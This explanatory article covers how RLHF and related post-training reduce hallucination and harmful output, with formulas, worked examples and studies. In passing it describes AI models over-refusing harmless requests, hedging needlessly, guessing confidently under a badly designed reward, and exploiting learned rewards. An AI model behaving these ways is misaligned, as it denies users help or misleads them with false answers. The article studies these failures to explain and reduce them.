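# Why RLHF reduces hallucination and harmful output in language models, and why its gains can erode in reasoning models

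## What counts as hallucination, as harmful output and as a reasoning model?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their answers. Developers use it to turn models that only continue text into assistants such as ChatGPT. It makes the assistants more useful and also seems to make them state fewer falsehoods. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) lists RLHF among the methods shown to reduce hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Developers also use it to keep models from producing abuse or dangerous instructions. Since 2024 they have added another kind of training, which rewards a model for reaching checkable answers to hard problems after long written reasoning. Researchers disagree about whether this newer training erodes some of RLHF's gains.

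### The stages of training

A large language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or part of a word) given the text so far, and writes by picking one token after another. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may continue with an answer or with more questions, as in an exam paper. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), an article for general readers that accompanied the paper by Kalai and colleagues, notes that the pretraining text has no labels marking statements as true or false, so the model learns only from examples of fluent language.

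Post-training is all the training that comes after pretraining. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers and pick the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices and to score any answer, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that score well. Many versions add a KL penalty, which lowers the score as the model's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model. An instruct model has had this kind of post-training, so it follows instructions and refuses some requests, but it has not been trained in long reasoning.

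A reasoning model writes a chain of thought, the intermediate text in which it works towards an answer, before it gives the answer. In the usual form of reasoning training, a program checks the final answer, for instance against the known solution of a mathematics problem, and the model receives an outcome reward if the answer passes. OpenAI (2025) trained its o3 and o4-mini models by large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought. Other developers use a cheaper method, distillation, in which a model learns to imitate chains of thought written by a stronger model.

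Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on post-training, distinguishes the stages by who or what scores the model's output. In Verma's account, SFT teaches form, RLHF and related methods teach taste using scores from a learned model, and training with checkable rewards teaches judgement using scores from a program.

The order of the stages is less settled than this outline suggests. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) lists training on preferences and training on mathematics or tool use as options for the last of three stages. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a recent reasoning model that went through SFT, then three stages of reinforcement learning almost entirely on checkable problems, and only then a short phase of RLHF for chat. The idea that reasoning training erodes earlier RLHF therefore fits only some recipes. Where RLHF comes last,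 the question is instead whether a short final phase is enough.

Some recent models can also answer with or without a long chain of thought. Comparing the two modes measures the effect of thinking before answering, but not the effect of the training that taught the model to do so, because both modes share that training.

### Hallucination

A hallucination is a plausible false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. It bears little resemblance to human hallucination, as Kalai and colleagues note. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

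The term "hallucination" covers two different failures. In the first, the model is given a text to summarise, translate or answer questions about, and its output contradicts that text or adds to it. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example of a contradiction, in which a summary says the US drug regulator rejected the first Ebola vaccine when the article says the regulator approved it in 2019. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example of an addition, in which a summary of an article about Paris says the city has Europe's largest rainforest. In the second kind of failure, the model answers from memory, using what training has left in its parameters, and states something false about the world. The birthday is one example. Another, also from the taxonomy, is the claim that hunters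 wiped out the "Parisian Tiger" in 1885, when no such animal ever existed.

Researchers often label the two "intrinsic" and "extrinsic", but they define these terms differently, so the plain descriptions are safer. *Theoretical Foundations* counts the Paris rainforest as extrinsic because the source article neither supports nor contradicts it. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of hallucination tests, would count it as intrinsic, because it uses that label for every departure from the supplied text and keeps "extrinsic" for statements at odds with the training data.

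A true statement can still be a hallucination of the first kind. Bang and colleagues imagine a document that says the 2024 Olympics took place on Mars. If a user asks where the document says the Games took place and the model answers "Paris", the answer is a hallucination because it contradicts the document, even though the Games really were in Paris.

They also hold that a false answer need not be a hallucination. A model whose training data end in September 2023 will name Tokyo as the site of the latest Summer Games. They count this as a factual error but not a hallucination, because the answer agrees with the training data. Kalai and colleagues define hallucination by falsehood, but note that others define it by whether the output is grounded in the training data. The disagreement has a limited effect on measurement, because a grader with an answer key marks "Tokyo" wrong under either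 definition, and test designers can exclude such questions. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short questions, and accepted only questions with a single answer that would not change over time. The broader definition, which counts any falsehood presented as fact as a hallucination, fits most of the measurements of RLHF and reasoning training.

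Short questions do not measure accuracy in long answers, which may contain dozens of factual claims, some true and some false. Wei and colleagues regard it as an open question whether a model that does well on short answers also writes accurate long ones.

### Abstention and calibration

Abstention means declining to answer a factual question, for example by saying "I don't know". Wei and colleagues grade answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Advice to look the matter up online counts as "not attempted". An answer that contains a wrong claim is incorrect even if the claim is hedged. One of their sample questions asks which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, and a reply that names the right player but adds that a teammate may also have scored is graded incorrect.

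Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. If a model is perfectly calibrated, three quarters of the answers it gives with 75% confidence are correct. Researchers can ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, or they can ask it the same question 100 times and compare the frequency of its most common answer with the accuracy of that answer.

Calibration is not the same as knowledge. A model that gets one question in ten right, and gives its confidence as 10% every time, is perfectly calibrated and of little use as a work of reference. What calibration offers is a sound basis for abstaining, since the model can decline whenever its confidence falls below some threshold. The right threshold depends on the cost of an error. Suppose, as in a scoring rule that Wei and colleagues discuss, that a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0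 and a wrong answer −*p*. A model with probability *q* of being right can expect

*q* − *p*(1 − *q*)

points from answering, which is more than zero only when *q* is greater than *p*/(1 + *p*). With *p* = 9 the model should answer only if it is at least 90% sure. With *p* = 0, which is what a test amounts to when it reports accuracy alone, a guess with any chance of success beats an abstention.

### Harmful output and refusal

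Harmful output covers toxic text, such as threats and hate speech, and help with dangerous requests, such as instructions for making a weapon. OpenAI's tests of o3 and o4-mini included harassment, extremist propaganda, sexual exploitation, illicit advice, sensitive personal data and instructions for self-harm. Harmfulness can't be checked against a recorded fact, as a birthday can. An automatic grader judged whether each output broke OpenAI's own policy, so "safe" in these results means allowed by the company's rules, and another developer might set different ones.

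Refusal means declining a request because the answer could cause harm. A model can err by complying when it should refuse, or by over-refusing, which means declining a harmless request that resembles a dangerous one. OpenAI's example of over-refusal is declining to translate "How do I build a bomb?" into Spanish.

Much of the literature does not distinguish refusal from abstention. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of abstention, defines it as any refusal to answer, whether because the question has no answer, the model is unsure, or a reply would conflict with human values. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise covers both limits of knowledge and safety. Conversely, Bang and colleagues use "refusal" for cases where a model says it lacks the relevant knowledge. Grouping the two makes some sense, since the user gets no answer in either case.

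Abstention and refusal need to be kept separate here. A model abstains because it doesn't know the answer, and refuses because of what the answer could lead to, even though it may know it. An accurate recipe for a nerve agent contains no hallucination, and its accuracy makes it more harmful. A wrong birthday is a hallucination but usually harms nobody. A change in training could make a model guess more on factual questions without affecting its refusals, or change its refusals without affecting how often it guesses, and a single figure for "declined to answer" would hide which had changed.

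### Four ways to count errors

When a model can abstain, "hallucination rate" has more than one meaning. Suppose we ask two models the same 100 factual questions. Model A answers 50 correctly, gets 40 wrong and abstains on 10. Model B answers 45 correctly, gets 15 wrong and abstains on 40.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: correct answers among all questions | 50/100 = 50% | 45/100 = 45% |
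| Wrong answers among all questions | 40/100 = 40% | 15/100 = 15% |
| Wrong answers among attempted questions | 40/90 = 44% | 15/60 = 25% |
| Wrong answers among questions not answered correctly | 40/50 = 80% | 15/55 = 27% |

Model A is more accurate but does worse on every other measure. OpenAI has published results showing this pattern in two of its own models. The slightly more accurate one gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

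All three error rates are in use. OpenAI's article defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all questions, which measures how often a user's question gets a false answer. Bang and colleagues divide by attempted questions only, as does one of the two rates in *KGHaluBench* (2026). This rate shows how far to trust an answer once the model has given one. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of factual recall, divides by the questions the model did not answer correctly, to measure how often a model answers wrongly when it lacks the right answer. Answers graded "partially correct" count in that denominator but not as errors. OpenAI reports a hallucination rate from its tests of o3 and o4-mini without stating the denominator.

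The last measure is easy to misread. A high rate shows that a model tends to guess rather than abstain, but most of its answers may still be correct. A model C that answered 90 questions correctly, got 8 wrong and abstained on 2 would have a rate of 80% (8 of the 10 questions it didn't answer correctly). Model A has the same rate but produces five times as many falsehoods.

None of these error rates is enough on its own, because a model could lower it by abstaining more. Bang and colleagues also report how often a model declines questions it should be able to answer, and *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* reports how often models abstain when they should and how often they abstain when they shouldn't. Instructions also affect these rates. Jackson and colleagues tell each model beforehand that abstaining is better than answering wrongly. For their short-answer test, Bang and colleagues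 draw the questions from Wikipedia, assume the models have trained on it, and count every abstention as a failure.

One could instead combine everything into a single score with the penalty *p* from above. Model A would score 50 − 40*p* points and model B 45 − 15*p*. The two tie at *p* = 0.2, so B scores higher when a wrong answer does more than a fifth as much harm as a right one does good. That condition surely holds for most uses in medicine or law, but it may not for a pub quiz.

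Suppose B is an instruct model and A is the same model after reasoning training. The developer could truthfully report that accuracy rose five points, and a critic could truthfully report that false answers more than doubled. Neither figure would explain why B abstained so readily or whether reasoning training caused the change. These unknowns correspond to the two questions at issue: why RLHF reduced false and harmful answers, and whether reasoning training reverses that reduction.

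## How does RLHF change what a model says?

RLHF changes how likely a model is to give each possible answer to a prompt. The best-documented early example is InstructGPT, which OpenAI made from its base model GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) includes the size of each dataset, the formulas and much of the guidance given to the people who judged the answers.

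### Demonstrations and comparisons

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, or labelers, through Upwork and Scale AI. It picked them with a screening test that measured how well they spotted sensitive content and how closely their rankings matched the researchers' own. Most were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia.

The first stage, supervised fine-tuning, used example answers that the labelers had written, covering about 13,000 prompts.

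The second stage used about 33,000 prompts, most of which customers had submitted to earlier versions of the model. For each prompt, a labeler ranked between 4 and 9 answers from best to worst. Ranking four answers yields 6 pairs and ranking nine yields 36, so there were far more comparisons than prompts. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) points out that people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one.

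The reward model learned from these pairs. It was a smaller relative of GPT-3, with 6 billion parameters against 175 billion, and its final layer produced a single number in place of next-token probabilities. For a prompt *x*, a preferred answer *y_w* and a rejected answer *y_l*, the loss that training tries to make small is

−log σ( *r*(*x*, *y_w*) − *r*(*x*, *y_l*) )

Here *r* is the reward model's score, and σ is the logistic function, σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The formula assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which each answer has a hidden score and the chance that someone prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the scores are equal, choices split evenly. If they differ by 1, about 73% of choices go to the higher-scoring answer, and if they differ by 2, about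 88% do.

The loss is large when the reward model gives a low probability to the labeler's choice. It is 0.31 if the model scores the preferred answer one point higher than the other, 0.69 if it scores them equally, and 1.31 if it scores the preferred answer one point lower. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change it.

Truth does not appear anywhere in this loss. A false answer gets a low score only if labelers tend to reject answers like it.

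### The objective

The third stage needed no new human labels. The model wrote answers to about 31,000 customer prompts, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) made high-scoring answers more likely, in small steps. The quantity that the training tries to maximise is

E[ *r*(*x*, *y*) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

π is the model in training, and π(*y*|*x*) is the probability it gives to answer *y* when the prompt is *x*. The reference model, π_ref, is the model after supervised fine-tuning. E is an average over prompts and over the answers that the model in training generates. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log( π(*y*|*x*) / π_ref(*y*|*x*) ) over those same answers. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the model in training shifts probability toward answers that were unlikely under the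 reference model. β sets the strength of the penalty for this divergence.

Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for this penalty. The reward model's scores are accurate only for answers similar to those it was trained on, so a language model that strays far from them can earn high scores for bad text. Without the penalty, the language model might also settle on a single high-scoring answer.

InstructGPT's objective also included a term that rewarded the model for predicting ordinary pretraining text. Without this term, the model's scores fell on several public tests, including reading comprehension. Ouyang and colleagues tried raising β as a simpler remedy, but that lowered the reward considerably and did not fully restore the test scores.

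If the reward is known, the first objective has an exact solution:

π\*(*y*|*x*) = π_ref(*y*|*x*) · exp( *r*(*x*, *y*)/β ) / *Z*(*x*)

*Z*(*x*) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. π\* maximizes the objective because, for a single prompt, the objective equals β log *Z*(*x*) − β · KL(π ‖ π\*). The first term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*.

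### A worked example

Suppose a user asks for someone's date of birth. The reference model gives the right date 20% of the time, a wrong date 60% of the time, and "I don't know" the other 20%. The reward is +1 for the right date, −1 for a wrong date, and 0 for "I don't know".

| Answer | Reference model | Reward | After training, β = 1 | After training, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right date | 20% | +1 | 56% | 84% |
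| Wrong date | 60% | −1 | 23% | 5% |
| "I don't know" | 20% | 0 | 21% | 11% |

For β = 1, we multiply 0.2 by e (about 2.72), multiply 0.6 by 1/e (about 0.37) and leave the last 0.2 unchanged. This gives 0.54, 0.22 and 0.20. We then divide each by their sum, 0.96, to get the percentages in the table.

The best model still gives a wrong date almost a quarter of the time because of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. A model that always gave the right date would get a reward of 1 but incur a penalty of log 5, or 1.61, for a total of −0.61. That is lower than the −0.40 the reference model scores with no RLHF. The mixture in the table scores −0.04. Halving β halves the penalty for any given change, and most of the wrong answers disappear.

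In this example, wrong answers fall with little rise in abstention because the right date was already fairly likely. If the reference model gave the right date only 0.1% of the time and a wrong one 79.9% of the time, the same rewards with β = 0.5 would produce about 2% right dates, 34% wrong dates and 63% "I don't know". Training multiplies the model's existing probabilities, so it can do little with an answer the model almost never gives. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from controlled experiments with checkable rewards, finding that success depends on whether the base model already gives the wanted behaviour enough probability.

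The formula applies equally to a bad reward. Suppose labelers cannot check the date and prefer any confident date to an admission of ignorance, so that correct and wrong dates both earn +1 and abstaining earns 0. With β = 1, the model would then give a wrong date 69% of the time, up from 60%, and abstain only 8% of the time.

The exact percentages should not be taken too literally, because the formula is a better guide to the direction of change than to its size. InstructGPT used β = 0.02, so a one-point difference in reward multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer over the other by e^50. At the exact optimum, a model would nearly always give its top-scoring answer. The actual run covered 256,000 sampled answers and presumably stopped well short of that optimum.

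### From one prompt to all the others

The solution describes one prompt whose reward is known. Real training adjusts parameters that the model uses for every prompt, so its effect on a new question depends on how the model generalises from the questions it was trained on. The objective does not determine whether rewarding "I don't know" for one person's obscure birthday makes that answer more likely only for that person, for birthdays in general, or for any question on which the model is unsure.

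InstructGPT generalised well in some respects. It could follow instructions in French, although more than 96% of its training data was in English. Given a request in French for a story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced more story prompts, while InstructGPT wrote the story.

InstructGPT's training generalised badly in some cases. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the model offered several theories and attributed some of them to "experts". Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the training set had too few questions with false premises. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. Ouyang and colleagues had told labelers to reward admissions of uncertainty, and they think the reward model learned to give hedged answers higher scores in general.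 Both explanations are guesses, since the researchers did not measure either behaviour systematically, but it is plausible that a sensible instruction about uncertainty also affected answers to questions that did not call for it.

### How good is the signal?

The labelers who produced the training data agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. The reward model predicted labelers' choices at a similar rate, 72.4% for labelers whose data it was trained on and 69.6% for other labelers.

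Given that level of agreement, even a perfect predictor could not get every choice right. If all the disagreement came from pairs that were toss-ups, the maximum accuracy would be about 73%, and the reward model would already be close to it. If every pair were equally contentious, the maximum would be about 84%. The published figures are not enough to tell which is closer to the truth.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment, describes the task as inferring a hidden reward from preferences that are noisy and may differ between people. Random noise tends to average out over many comparisons. Mistakes that most labelers share are a bigger problem, because the reward model learns them as if they were preferences. OpenAI reduced this risk somewhat by generally telling labelers to skip tasks they lacked the expertise for.

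The researchers told labelers to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing training data. For the final evaluations, they told labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, describing these as "what we really care about". In one example from the evaluation guide, a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail. A good answer corrects the premise, and "It's not totally clear" is a bad one. The guide still allowed labelers to prefer a much more helpful answer if it was only slightly less truthful and little was at stake.

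The researchers prioritized helpfulness in training because prioritizing harmlessness would have meant deciding which requests the model should refuse, and they wanted to postpone those decisions. The right refusals differ between applications, and a model might also learn to refuse innocent requests. Labelers still took truthfulness into account, and InstructGPT became more truthful even though its reward did not rank truth highest. A reward that ranked truth highest might have improved truthfulness further.

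The method worked very well on its main measure, labelers' preferences. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and they preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3 with 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues caution that this aligned the model with a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers, and not with human values more broadly. Training the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computing that went into GPT-3.

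### Direct preference optimisation and AI feedback

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same kind of comparisons but has no separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the exact solution above and solve it for the reward:

*r*(*x*, *y*) = β log( π\*(*y*|*x*) / π_ref(*y*|*x*) ) + β log *Z*(*x*)

Computing *Z*(*x*) would mean summing over every possible answer, which is impractical. But the reward model's loss contains only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so *Z*(*x*) cancels. Substituting gives a loss that one can apply to the language model directly:

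−log σ( β log[ π(*y_w*|*x*) / π_ref(*y_w*|*x*) ] − β log[ π(*y_l*|*x*) / π_ref(*y_l*|*x*) ] )

Training raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones, with the largest adjustments for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat PPO-based RLHF at summarisation and single-turn dialogue.

DPO's drawback is that it learns from a fixed set of answers, while reinforcement learning scores the answers the model writes during training. If a model favours a particular wrong date that appears in none of the comparisons, DPO can't directly make that date less likely. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a detailed post-training recipe from Amazon, uses reinforcement learning instead of DPO so that the reward acts on the model's own answers.

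With AI feedback, a language model rather than a person compares the answers, usually by following written principles or a rubric. The rest of the pipeline can stay the same. The best-known version is Anthropic's Constitutional AI. AI feedback is much cheaper than paying people, but it won't correct errors that the judge shares with the model in training. For example, a judge that has learned the wrong date for an event will reward answers that give that date.

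### What developers use now

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports that most providers still rely heavily on RLHF and some use DPO, but that they disclose little about the process. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic mentions crowd workers who select preferred answers and says that post-training aims at the values in a written constitution. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists user interactions, data from vendors and professionals, and model-written examples for purposes that include safety. Neither document specifies how much of the training signal comes from human comparisons.

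Open recipes are more informative, and they show that humans now supply a smaller share of the preference data. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained a reward model on 82,000 preference pairs. Some came from human annotators. Others paired a good answer from a weaker model with a deliberately bad answer from a stronger one, produced, for example, by giving it a slightly off-topic prompt. The bad answers had to come from the stronger model because the pairs would otherwise have been too easy for the reward model to tell apart.

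Chang and colleagues used a publicly available reward model and about 76,000 prompts from a public dataset, without collecting new human judgements. They made RLHF the last of eight training stages because a learned reward is the easiest kind to exploit. The stage was meant to make answers concise, helpful and harmless. It raised the model's win rate from 83% to 89% on a test of hard open-ended prompts, and from 39% to 53% on creative writing. When they tried a more varied set of prompts, the reward model could not score the answers reliably, and the language model got worse at scientific reasoning and following instructions.

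Other developers have dropped the conventional reward model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model that, during its own training, also grades answers to hard-to-check tasks against written rubrics, with only a small set of human annotations. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with checkable rewards only, which its developers chose partly because noise from a reward model could overwhelm the training signal. According to Verma, developers of reasoning models and agents often skip preference training and go straight from an instruct model to checkable rewards. Human comparisons then affect the final model only if they were used to train the instruct model.

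## Why should feedback reduce hallucination when imitation does not?

Supervised fine-tuning and RLHF both start from a base model that already states falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining would produce some of these falsehoods even if every sentence in the training text were true. How well post-training removes them depends partly on whether the model learns by copying answers people wrote or from scores given to its own answers.

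### Why base models hallucinate

The proof links writing valid statements to an easier task, judging whether a given statement is valid. Take a set of plausible statements, and let |V| be the number of valid ones and |E| the number of errors. In the judging task, half the statements come from the training distribution, so they are valid, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can serve as the judge if we say that a statement passes when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. The result is

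error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is how often the model generates an error, and δ is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the passing statements and the total the training distribution gives them.

The judge can make two kinds of mistake. It can pass an error, which happens only when the model gives that error a probability above 1/|E|. The model's total probability of generating passed errors is therefore at least the share of errors that the judge passes. The judge can also fail a valid statement. If failed statements make up a share *r* of the training distribution, the model must give failed statements a total probability within δ of *r*. The valid ones can hold at most |V|/|E| of this, because each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, and the rest falls on errors. Adding the lower bounds for passed and failed errors gives the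 formula. The factor of 2 appears because valid statements and errors each make up half of the judge's test.

For example, if a person's birthday never appears in the training text, a model with no information about it spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the judge marks every date as wrong, including the right one. The judge is therefore wrong on half of its test, and the formula gives the model an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

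Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing to estimate how often a base model will be asked for a birthday that its training text never gave. The share of observations in a sample that occur exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next observation will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, then about 20% of birthday questions should concern people whose birthdays are not in the text, and a base model should get at least about that share wrong.

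The exact bound is somewhat weaker because it subtracts three terms: δ, a term that equals 2/364 for birthdays, and (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N*, where *N* is the number of training examples. If δ is zero, the 20% bound falls to about 19% with a billion examples and about 8% with a million.

The result also assumes that the training text contains no errors, that each fact can be written in only one way, and that questions arrive with the same frequencies as in training. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors, if anything, where these three assumptions fail. The facts must also be arbitrary, so that nobody could work out one person's birthday from other people's. Finally, the result assumes that δ is small. Kalai and colleagues argue that it should be, because a model with a large δ could lower its pretraining loss just by rescaling its probabilities, and training would normally have made that improvement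 already.

A small δ is a weak form of calibration, so calibration and hallucination occur together in a base model. If the model cannot predict a birthday reliably, it spreads its probability over many dates. But it then writes one of those dates, and the reader sees only a confident answer. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would match the training text very poorly.

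Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. Santosh Vempala, a coauthor, said in a December 2025 talk that post-training could in principle reduce the hallucination rate to zero.

Base models also repeat misconceptions and conspiracy theories that appear in their training text. The correct answer is often in the text too, and in those cases post-training only has to make it more likely than the popular mistake. Questions whose answers the model never learned are harder, because the only good response is to abstain.

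### What imitation teaches

Supervised fine-tuning still trains the model to predict the next token, but on answers that someone else wrote. The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg (2023) argues that, for questions of fact, this training "teaches the model to lie". His essay builds on a 2023 talk by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI.

The technology news site The Decoder reported Schulman's examples. Suppose the fine-tuning data ask for the genre of *Star Wars* and give the answer "Sci-Fi". The model has met this fact in pretraining, so what it learns is to answer questions with facts it has. Now suppose the data ask for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo and give the answer "Solo". If the model never met that fact, it learns to produce a film title without knowing one. The answer in the data is true in both cases. Only the second example teaches the model to make things up, and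 the person who wrote the examples can't tell which is which, because nobody has shown them what the model knows. ("Knows" is shorthand here for being able to give the right answer fairly reliably.)

Imitation may also teach a model to withhold facts it has, if it copies "I don't know" from a writer who lacked the answer. Goldberg expects both faults in models that imitate ChatGPT's outputs, because what they know will differ from what ChatGPT knows.

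A hypothetical example shows how much hallucination imitation could cause. Suppose a labeler knows the answers to 80% of questions and writes "I don't know" for the rest. A model trained to imitate the labeler knows the answers to 50%, and whether it knows an answer is unrelated to whether the labeler does. The model can't predict from a new question whether the labeler would have known the answer, so it answers 80% of the time whether or not it knows. On 100 new questions, it gives 40 right answers and 40 wrong ones, and abstains on 20, including 10 it could have answered. A model that abstained only when it didn't know the answer would give 50 right answers and no wrong ones.

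Feedback on the model's own answers avoids the problem because the grader doesn't need to know what the model knows. The model's answers score well when it knows the relevant fact and badly when it doesn't, because then they are usually wrong. According to The Decoder, Schulman holds that imitation can teach a model the phrases for expressing uncertainty, but reinforcement learning has to teach it when to use them.

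Goldberg also argues for reinforcement learning on the grounds that demonstrations contain only good answers, while a score can also penalise a wrong answer the model was inclined to give. That argument applies to any subject, whereas his argument about knowledge is specific to facts. He says the argument about knowledge "provably holds", but one step in it is empirical. As he notes, a model might simply memorise "Solo", which would do no harm. Such examples do damage only if the model generalises from them to other questions.

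### The threshold for answering

The test-scoring rule from the first section can also serve as a reward in training. If a right answer scores +1, a wrong one −*c* and an abstention 0, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model's chance of being right, *q*, is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*).

| Penalty *c* | Answer only if *q* exceeds | Expected reward from answering at *q* = 20% | At *q* = 60% | At *q* = 90% |
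|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 75% | −2.2 | −0.6 | 0.6 |

With no penalty, training will favour guessing. With *c* = 3, a model that is 60% sure does better to abstain. Kalai and colleagues propose the same rule for tests, which would state the threshold *t* in the instructions and charge *t*/(1 − *t*) for an error. (They print a penalty of 2 for a 75% threshold, but their formula gives 3.)

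Reinforcement learning can produce this behaviour only if something in the model tracks *q* and the model already abstains sometimes. Goldberg suggests introducing "I don't know" with some supervised fine-tuning, then adjusting its use with reinforcement learning. He warns that both methods could make a model say it too often.

### Experiments with unfamiliar facts

In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025) tested how models generalise from unfamiliar fine-tuning examples. They counted a question as unfamiliar if the base model did badly on it. They hypothesised that a model can't connect an unfamiliar question to its answer, so it learns the best blind guess for all the unfamiliar questions and gives that guess when asked new unfamiliar questions.

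The first experiment used multiple-choice questions with Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta. One version of the training data spread the answers to unfamiliar questions evenly over A, B, C and D, and a second version used only B or C. Both of the resulting models favoured the right answer on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions moved toward an even spread over the four letters, and the second's moved toward an even split between B and C. This is hard to explain unless the models had learned a separate habit for questions they couldn't answer.

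The researchers then fine-tuned three models on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short answers. The first, trained on the true answer to every question, gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. The second, trained to say "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, abstained more instead. The third was trained with the same number of "I don't know" labels attached to questions at random, and its rate of abstention did not depend on familiarity, like that of the imitator in the made-up case above. The second model's results also show that some usable signal of *q* exists, since it abstained more on unfamiliar questions even when tested on questions that were not in its training data.

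Kang and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning behaved consistently with the threshold rule. A right answer scored +2 and a wrong one −3. When abstaining also scored −3, a guess could never do worse than an abstention, and the model guessed more often as questions became less familiar. When abstaining scored 0, guessing had the higher expected score only if the chance of being right was above 60%, and the model abstained more often as questions became less familiar. Supervised fine-tuning had already taught these models to abstain, so the result supports Goldberg's two-step recipe more than it supports reinforcement learning on its own.

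Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied a different kind of harm in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, namely how training on new facts affects the facts a model already knows. They asked PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, each question 170 times and classed a fact as unknown if the model never got it right. They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized datasets with different shares of unknown facts.

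The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones, and at first they did little harm. If training stopped when accuracy on held-out questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, removing the unknown facts made almost no difference. After 50 passes, when the model had learned them all, they clearly reduced accuracy. When the training set contained only unknown facts, accuracy on questions that the base model always got right was 96% at the early stopping point and 56% after 50 passes. Accuracy also fell on other kinds of question. For example, training on unknown facts about where places are could make the model worse at saying who founded a company.

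Gekhman and colleagues' results support the imitation argument and suggest stopping fine-tuning early as an easy remedy, but a later study makes that remedy look less safe. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) invented people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a degree subject. They taught a small model the facts about some of these people, then fine-tuned it for just three passes. When every fine-tuning example of one attribute, such as the university, concerned people the model had not been taught about, its accuracy on that attribute for the people it had been taught about fell by more than half. Mixing known and unknown examples did much less damage. Even a small number of unknown examples was harmful if there were no known ones of the same type.

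Dang and colleagues traced the errors to attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs the parts of its input. After training on unknown facts, the model gave less weight to the person's name and relied more on the wording around it. Adding a small amount of known material near the end of training undid much of the harm. A typical fine-tuning set probably mixes known and unknown facts of most types, so the effect in practice is likely milder than in the worst case they constructed.

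In *FLAME* (2024), Lin, Gao and colleagues tested what happens when a model is trained on answers more accurate than its own. They had Llama 2 7B write short biographies, either from memory or with access to retrieved documents, and trained it on the results. The score below, from an automatic checker, is roughly the percentage of a biography's claims that are correct.

| Model | Score | Correct claims per biography | Wrong claims per biography |
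|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, from memory | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Base model with retrieval | 55.4 | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| SFT on biographies written from memory | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| SFT on biographies written with retrieval | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
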